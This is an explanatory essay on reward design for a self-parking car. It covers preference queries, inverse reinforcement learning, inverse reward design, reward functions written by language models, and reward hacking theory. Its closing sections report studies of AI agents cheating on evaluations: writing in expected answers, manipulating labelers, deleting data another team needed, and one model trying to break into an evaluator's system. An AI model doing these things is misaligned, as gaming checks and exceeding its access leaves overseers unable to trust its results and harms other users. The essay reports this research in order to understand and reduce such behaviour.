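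The program generates made-up runs for a person to compare. It writes two lists of outcomes that differ in exactly the way the question requires, even if no car could produce them, and it can round the numbers to make them easier to read. Shi and Knox compare this to asking "would you rather" questions. The method needs no simulation and can cover rare outcomes. But a person comparing the lists sees only the outcome variables the designer has chosen, so they won't notice what happens to the bumper if those variables leave it out.

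Every question splits the remaining region, so no answer can contradict the earlier ones. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also hides mistakes. Suppose a change of direction is really worth 25 seconds to the person, who rejects 22.5 seconds by accident. The range shrinks to between 15 and 22.5, which permanently excludes the correct value. The person will accept every later offer, and the estimate will end up just below 22.5. A long run of identical answers is the only sign of the mistake. Shi and Knox report no experiment, so it's hard to say how often this would happen with real people.

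### Learning from a good driver

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that observed behavior would maximize. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) used this approach for a robotic car in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*. Their algorithm inferred from a few demonstrations how to trade off the different criteria in the car's path planning.

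A demonstration amounts to a comparison between the driver's run and every other run that was possible. Suppose a driver parks in 40 seconds with one change of direction. The driver could also have parked in 25 seconds with two changes, or gone once around the lot and entered nose first, which takes 75 seconds and no changes. If time costs 0.1 points per second and the driver made the best choice, then

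$$-4 - w \ge -2.5 - 2w \quad\text{and}\quad -4 - w \ge -7.5$$

so $w$ is between 1.5 and 3.5. Every value in that range explains the driving equally well, and watching the same driver park in the same bay a thousand times would not narrow it.

A reward of 0 for everything explains any driving, because it makes every behavior equally good. Adding a potential to the right reward function also does not change what the driver would do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts all reward functions into groups whose members would produce the same data. Even unlimited data can identify only the group, which does no harm if all its members lead to the same result in the intended use.

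By this standard, an added potential is harmless. The range for $w$ is harmless in the driver's own bay but not elsewhere. In a new bay, the car may have to choose between a 30-second route with two changes and a 55-second route with one. It should take the faster route at $w$ = 2 and the smoother one at $w$ = 3. Demonstrations in more bays would narrow the range. Many methods instead add an assumption that picks out a single reward function, but Skalse and colleagues prefer to describe what the data leaves open.

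The penalty for scraping is especially hard to infer, because good drivers rarely scrape. If a driver avoids a maneuver that would save 10 seconds at a 5% risk of a scrape, the penalty must be at least 20 points. Penalties of 50 and 5,000 are both consistent with that choice, but they would lead the car to behave differently. If parking earns 10 points and staying out earns 0, a car with a penalty of 50 would try a narrow bay at any risk below one in six, while a car with a penalty of 5,000 would try it only at a risk below about one in 500.

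*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) cites research suggesting that people prefer self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves when demonstrating. A car whose reward function was inferred from its owner's parking could therefore park too boldly for the owner's liking as a passenger.

Copying the driver, known as imitation learning, avoids the ambiguity because it produces a policy without a reward function. But it depends even more on what the driver did. *Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* lists rare layouts and recoveries from mistakes as typical gaps in the data. A driver who never gets stuck at an angle in the bay can't show the car how to get out of that position. A reward function still applies in that position, even if its weights are uncertain.

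### The designer's formula as evidence

In inverse reward design, the designer does write a reward function, but the car treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer usually writes a formula that works well in the training situations. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights the designer wrote and $w$ for the true ones, the probability of writing $\tilde w$ is

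$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, G(\tilde w;\, w)}$$

Here $G(\tilde w; w)$ is the return, measured by $w$, that the car would earn in the training lots if it followed $\tilde w$. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The car then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable values of $w$ from $\tilde w$.

Suppose every training lot is paved with asphalt, and the designer subtracts 0.1 points per second. The car then parks in 20 seconds, whereas with the opposite sign it would wait until the 100-second limit. If the correct penalty is 0.1 points per second, the car's true return is −2 with the minus sign and −10 with the plus sign, so at β = 1 a designer choosing between them would write the minus sign 99.97% of the time. If each second instead deserved a reward of 0.1 points, the designer would write the minus sign only 0.03% of the time. The minus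 sign is therefore strong evidence that the car should park quickly.

In a new lot, a strip of fresh concrete lies between the car and its bay. The reward function has a weight for concrete, but the designer left it at 0 because no training lot had any. Any other weight would have led to the same driving in training, so the 0 is no evidence of how the designer values crossing concrete. If crossing the strip could be worth −5, 0 or 5 points, each value remains as likely as it was before the designer's choice was known.

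| Route | Time | Return if crossing is worth −5 | If 0 | If +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the concrete | 10 s | −6 | −1 | 4 |
| Around it | 20 s | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A car that took the written formula literally would cross the strip, because crossing has a return of −1 and driving around has a return of −2. A car that averaged over the three possibilities would also cross, because the average return for crossing is also −1. The uncertainty helps only if the car plans cautiously, for example by comparing the worst cases. The worst case is −6 for crossing and −2 for driving around, so the car drives around.

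Even this depends on what counts as zero. If the car measured all returns relative to crossing, driving around would return +4, −1 or −6. The worst of these, −6, is lower than the 0 for crossing, so the car would cross. In early tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they measured rewards relative to the typical driving in training, which here means driving on asphalt.

The main experiment used a grid of dirt and grass for training and added lava for the test. Agents that treated the reward as evidence entered the lava less often than agents that took it literally. This worked even when the agents received only raw sensor readings, with no label for lava. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets had already labeled each cell, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

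The method makes the car cautious about everything new, good or bad. A car that avoids fresh concrete would also avoid a new, smoother kind of pavement. The true reward function, or one close to it, must also be among the possibilities. If the sensors don't distinguish wet concrete from dry, no weight on "concrete" will make the car avoid only the wet kind.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) applies the same idea to make the designer's work easier. The designer writes a separate reward function for each training situation, such as a wide bay or a bay beside a wall, and the program looks for weights that would make all of them sensible choices. In user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, this took 51.4% less time than writing one reward function for all situations, and the results had 69.8% less regret in new situations.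 The advantage was largest when each situation involved only some of the relevant features. Participants were recreating behavior the researchers showed them, so the studies didn't test whether people know what they want.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that looks for the missing situations. It searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one in which the designer's next revision would reveal most about the true reward, then shows the designer that environment and asks for a revision. In a simulated lane-merging task, the current reward function often failed in the environments the program chose, and the car's behavior in new environments improved faster. For parking, the program might show the designer the lot with the concrete before any car drives there, but only if the collection includes such a lot.

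### Letting a language model write the formula

A language model can write a complete reward function, including the choice of terms. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) started a line of systems that automate the designer's usual trial and error. The system gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a simulator, without its reward function. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions as code. The system trained a policy on each one, scored the policies, and gave GPT-4 the best candidate to revise. Each search had five rounds, and the system ran five searches per task, for up to 400 training runs.

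Besides the score, the model received the value of each reward term at several points in training. These values can help show what went wrong, which the score alone doesn't. If a parking policy never succeeds while its reward for standing in the lane keeps rising, the car has probably learned to stay there, and the model can change that term.

Eureka's rewards did better than those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. This may be partly because Eureka makes more attempts. A single search tries up to 80 reward functions, while people in Booth and colleagues' study of trial-and-error design tried about four in an hour. However, Ma and colleagues trained every policy with settings that suited the human-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. *LearningFlow* (2025) applies a similar cycle to city driving and has one language model analyze the task before another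 writes the reward.

Eureka needs a score to choose between candidate reward functions, and in these tests the benchmark supplied it. For parallel parking, one could use Özkaya and Gauger's 100-point score. The language model would search for any reward function that raises this score, regardless of how often the car changes direction.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) set a humanoid robot the task of walking up to a package and gently pushing it to a target. With Eureka's reward functions, the robot kicked or threw the package to the target, which still passed the success test. Lee and colleagues added a model that uses videos of each policy to rate every part of the task and describe what went wrong. The robot then pushed the package as intended.

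The reward now depends on the video model's judgment of what counts as good behavior, so the model's errors can pass into the reward. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge policies during the search and GPT-4.1 to rate how well the final behavior matched the instructions. Both models come from the same company, so they could easily miss the same flaws.

In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing these systems. It includes 14 published methods, six of which the researchers compared using the same amount of training. REvolve was the strongest on most groups of tasks, while the others performed similarly. Later rounds of revision brought smaller improvements, probably because the language models mostly adjusted weights instead of changing the structure of the formula.

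The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped: keeping each policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, summarizing the feedback for the language model, ranking candidates by task success, and giving the model the last four turns of the exchange. Many of the ideas that made little difference were the researchers' own. By combining simple choices and trying only 24 configurations, they built two systems that ranked above all six published ones when the search could use the benchmark's score, and above all but REvolve when it couldn't.

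High scores didn't guarantee good behavior. The nine unnatural humanoid policies and the scratching robot that pressed too hard, described earlier, came from this benchmark. Only two of the researchers rated the recordings, but 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings on the humanoid tasks were the lowest possible, so more raters probably wouldn't have changed that result.

The ratings also show where a video judge is likely to fail. People's ratings of success correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple tasks with a robot arm, 0.36 for the assistive robot and 0.26 for the humanoid. The force of a contact is invisible in a video, and speed is hard to judge when a robot flails. A judge of parking videos would have the same trouble with a tire that lightly touches the curb. BIRD recommends giving the judge measurements such as force and speed along with the video, but someone must again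 know which measurements matter.

### Asking the model to choose instead of to calculate

If training runs are too expensive or dangerous, a language model can write the reward function without seeing any training results. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how well this works and proposed an alternative called Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS).

EARS has two stages. In the first, one language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might care about, decide what the available data can measure, and write a small set of reward terms as code, with a plausible range for each. For parking, the ranges might be 10 to 120 seconds for time and 0 to 10 for changes of direction. In the second stage, a program draws imaginary runs at random from these ranges and presents them in pairs to choose between,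 much as Shi and Knox propose. It picks the pair for which the choice is hardest to predict from earlier choices. The runs in a pair differ in at most two terms, which should make them easier to compare. The choices determine the weights of the terms.

The experiments used the model Gemini 3 and covered pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway traffic, with two true reward functions for each. A language model wrote the most detailed descriptions from the code of the true reward function. Another model then either wrote a reward function directly from this description or used it to answer EARS's questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored the resulting reward functions with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 when a reward function ranks runs exactly as the true one does.

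| Task | What the true reward favors | Direct writing | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | A balance of infections and restrictions | Near 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic | Strict, steady restrictions | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin | Low health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin | Low treatment cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic | A balance of speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic | Speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

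In three of the six cases, the model wrote a poorly aligned reward function even from a description more detailed than most people could give. The two traffic rows suggest that one reason is that words like "important" and "more important" don't specify how much of one goal to give up for another. Direct writing reproduced the true ranking perfectly when only speed mattered, but did badly when the formula also had to trade speed against distance. For insulin with low health risks, the detailed description barely improved on the 0.16 the model scored without any description of the goal.

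EARS did better in five of the six cases, though the scores are averages of only three repetitions and some vary widely. It didn't solve the traffic problem. On that problem, with a shorter description of the kind a careful person might write, EARS scored about 0 and direct writing scored 0.27. If the language model misinterprets the trade-off in the description, its choices will be consistently wrong, and asking it more questions won't help.

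In a separate test, the choices came from the true reward function instead of a language model, and EARS again did better than direct writing wherever direct writing did badly. The true reward function can't score imaginary runs, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a substitute to the same 500 simulated runs they later used for the evaluation, which makes this weaker evidence than it seems.

No people answered questions in either test. The version of EARS that assumes error-free answers used 1,000 of them, which would take a person nearly three hours at ten seconds each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people can make sensible choices between runs that could never happen, such as a car that changes direction ten times in ten seconds.

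## Whether better agents exploit a wrong reward more

The MathWorks reward worked for a car that couldn't stop. Once the car had a brake, it could collect more points by waiting just outside the bay than by parking. The broader worry is that a more skilled agent can find ways to earn reward that the designer didn't intend and that a clumsier agent would miss.

Greater skill can also make an agent less likely to exploit a wrong reward. In highway-env, a car that hasn't yet learned to park loses fewer points by hitting a wall than by wandering around the lot, but a car that drives well scores higher by parking. Other faults take no skill to exploit. The highway-env success test accepts a car that is still moving, so a car can pass without ever learning to brake.

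### When a proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives a formal definition. A proxy reward and a true objective are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no two policies are like this, the proxy is unhackable.

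Suppose the true objective for the hasty and careful maneuvers in the curb example subtracts 50 points per contact. Proxy A omits this penalty. Proxy B awards 1 point for any parking maneuver that takes at least 30 seconds and scores nothing else.

| Policy | Proxy A | Proxy B | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks hastily | 8 | 0 | −7 |
| Parks carefully | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Declines the bay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
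| Tosses a coin between hasty and careful | 7 | 0.5 | −1 |

Proxy A is hackable because switching from careful to hasty parking raises it from 6 to 8 while the true return falls from 5 to −7. Proxy B never reverses the order of the first three policies, although it scores hasty parking and declining the same. The coin toss makes it hackable, because Proxy B ranks tossing the coin above declining the bay, while the true objective ranks it below.

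Hackable proxies are nearly unavoidable. The paper proves that if policies may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same return. This is because both returns are weighted sums of how often the car takes each action in each state. If the two sets of weights point in different directions, some small change in behavior raises one sum and lowers the other, and a policy that can randomize can make that change. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this, since they can still vary a little in every direction.

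With a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does. The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward for two of the rooms never ranks a worse plan above a better one, but a reward for the attic alone ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

The definition is strict, so a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. Proxy B is hackable, but careful parking scores highest in the table on both the proxy and the true objective. A half-trained car that still hurries every other time does worse than one that stays out, but further training fixes that. With Proxy A, further training leads to the hasty maneuver. The theorem covers both proxies, so we can't use it to predict whether a better agent will do more harm.

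Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy, is the broader observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses this by splitting a learned reward into $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is true quality and $s$ is a feature that only correlated with quality in the data. Suppose people rated recordings in which good parkers also drove slowly, and the reward became 80% parking quality and 20% slowness. Raising parking quality by 0.1 would add 0.08 to the reward, while raising slowness by 0.5 would add 0.1. If slow driving is easier to learn than better parking, training will mostly produce slow driving, and a high reward will no longer indicate a well-parked car.

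### Larger networks and a blocked on-ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, directly tested whether better agents exploit a wrong reward more. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulators, which covered highway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin doses and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, mainly varying the size of the neural network, and scored the agents by the true reward. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

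In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a highway from an on-ramp. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Suppose 19 cars on the highway slow to 20 meters per second to let one car in, so all 20 drive at that speed. If the joining car stops on the ramp instead, the others can drive at 22, and the average over all 20 rises to 19 × 22/20 = 20.9, even though one car never arrives. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp.

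The true reward fell with larger networks for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly as the agent switched to a different kind of behavior. Such a switch is hard to predict because smaller networks show little sign of it. Pan and colleagues tried to detect it by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of the three detectors they report performed close to chance in at least one of five tasks.

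They also varied other kinds of ability. More precise control in the traffic simulator and more testing for infections in the COVID simulator both lowered the true reward somewhat. Longer training also lowered it in Riverraid, under a proxy reward that had seemed harmless when only the network's size changed.

The other four proxies did not cause this kind of harm as the networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points in the actual game. Of the five harmful cases, the insulin task is debatable. The larger networks kept patients healthier but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true objective was cost. A later study used the same simulator with health as the true objective and cost as the proxy. The original researchers also made all nine proxies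 faulty on purpose, so five out of nine cannot be used to estimate how often an honest attempt to write a reward function would fail.

### Staying close to a trusted driver

Most of these proxies correlated well with the true reward, but agents still exploited some of them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a less strict definition of reward hacking on this finding. The definition starts from a base policy, such as an ordinary driver's behavior. A formula counts as a proxy if its rewards correlate with the true rewards in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

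Closeness to the bay is a proxy in this sense, since ordinary drivers who stop near its center have usually parked well. A car with a brake can stay just outside the bay for the whole episode, but ordinary drivers almost never stay there for minutes at a time, so the correlation is not evidence about that behavior.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on what training does to the true return. Let $r$ be the correlation and $g$ the gain in proxy return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward. The gain in true return, in its own standard deviations, is at least

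$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time given to each combination of situation and action. For each combination, the new policy's share is squared and divided by the base policy's share. $\chi^2$ is the sum of these results, minus 1.

Suppose ordinary drivers spend 1% of their time standing just outside the bay, and the trained car spends 20% there but otherwise divides its time as they do. Then $\chi^2$ = 0.04/0.01 + 0.64/0.99 − 1 ≈ 3.65. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy return has to rise by 1.15 standard deviations before the formula rules out a loss of true return. If the car spends only 2% of its time there, a rise of 0.06 standard deviations is enough. The formula gives no guarantee if the car gets into situations that ordinary drivers never enter.

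The remedy is to train with a penalty that grows with $\chi^2$. Developers of language models commonly penalize differences in actions instead, but a car that steers only slightly further left at every step can end up in a different part of the lot. In the insulin task, penalizing differences in actions failed to improve on the base policy. The table gives the median true return over five training runs with the $\chi^2$ penalty.

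| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not attempted |

For the chatbot, the "true" reward was itself a learned model, larger than the proxy. The researchers didn't train on it because they found that a chatbot trained on it enough could exploit it too.

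These results are somewhat flattering, because the researchers picked the strength of the penalty that gave the best true return, which a designer who has only the proxy can't do. In April 2026, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proposed a method that avoids this. For each policy, it considers every reward function with correlation $r$ to the proxy, finds the one that makes the policy look worst, and improves the policy against that one. The guaranteed gain in true return is then

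$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

This is zero exactly where the older formula is, at $g = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The new formula therefore clears no additional policies, but it gives a more exact estimate of how much a policy could gain or lose.

In the traffic task, the worst-case return was −268 with the new method and about −19,600 with the older one, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. On the true reward, the new method did slightly worse than the older one, scoring −750 against −666, while the base policy scored −1,004. In the pandemic task, the older method scored below the base policy and the new one scored above it.

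The first comparison is unsurprising, because a method that trains for the worst case should do well there. The method is also sensitive to the value of $r$, which nobody knows in advance. In the traffic task, it had a better true return than the base policy at only two of the eight values from 0.1 to 0.8 (0.3 and 0.4). With matching penalties, the older method did better than the base policy at six of the eight. However, Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 using the worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward.

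Both methods limit how far a more skilled agent can depart from a policy that people already accept. A parking designer could use a conventional planner as the base policy. The car would then improve on the planner in the places where the planner often drives, but would have little freedom to invent maneuvers, good or bad.

### When the success test is a set of software tests

A language-model agent carries out tasks on a computer by writing and running commands. If the task is to write a program, the success test is often a set of software tests that run the program and compare its output with the expected output. Passing them is a proxy for working software, much as a position within the tolerance is a proxy for being parked.

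Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions their developers hadn't expected in *AI Finds A Way*. They distinguish systems that game the training signal from systems that break constraints the developers had thought secure, and suggest that modern language models' abilities can make both problems worse. In one example, language models manipulated a labeling system to make their own performance look better.

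Other cases come from tests of finished models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) lists earlier reports of models that wrote the expected answers straight into their programs. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for cheating. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes one run of this benchmark, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files.

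| Parking error | What goes wrong | Counterpart in a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| A car driving through the bay counts as parked | The test checks a sign of success that is easier to produce than success | The agent writes the expected answers into its program, as AISI notes |
| The reward has no curb term, so the car drives over the curb | The score ignores damage along the way | The agent frees up space by deleting 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, as Faisal reports |
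| A car graded by its own camera stops where a wall hides the line | The agent can influence the measurement | Models manipulate the system that labels their performance, as Dharna and colleagues recount |

The comparison is limited because the parking car learns over millions of steps from the score it exploits, while a language model in one of these tests usually isn't learning from the test's score. If the model cheats, the habit comes from earlier training, which in that respect is closer to goal misgeneralization.

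### Ability and tendency

If ability alone determined how often agents cheat, the most capable models would cheat most often. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, using the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal also reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table also uses figures reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

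| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the most capable models available, rarely cheated. Google's newer models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. AISI also found no clear tendency for more capable models to try to cheat more often on cybersecurity tasks, although every model it tested tried at least some of the time. AISI concludes that the details of training substantially affect how often models try to cheat.

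This doesn't contradict the traffic experiment, because the two measured different things. Pan and colleagues trained agents on a flawed reward and found that the larger ones exploited it more. Gray Swan tests finished models, whose developers may have trained them not to cheat. An agent needs the ability to find and exploit a flaw, but it may have that ability and not use it. For example, a model that can write software can presumably also write a program that only prints the expected answers, whether or not it chooses to.

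An agent's tendency to exploit a wrong reward can change while its ability stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't.

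A single cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting. Like an average number of curb contacts, it can also hide the fact that the problem is concentrated in a few situations. A model that always cheated in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the others would score only 4%.

Rates may also be low because some cheating went unnoticed. AISI calls its figures lower bounds, and questioning the models it tested did not reliably reveal cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for these loopholes, but a skilled agent may find others.

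Ability also affects how much damage a single cheat can do. One of AISI's tasks was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A less capable model might have been just as inclined to cheat but unable to get that far.

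None of these tests measure what happens when a developer keeps training a capable model on a flawed score. The traffic experiment is a closer comparison, though its networks were tiny by current standards. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs today could learn to cheat more often if further training rewarded programs for passing tests that a list of memorized answers would also pass.
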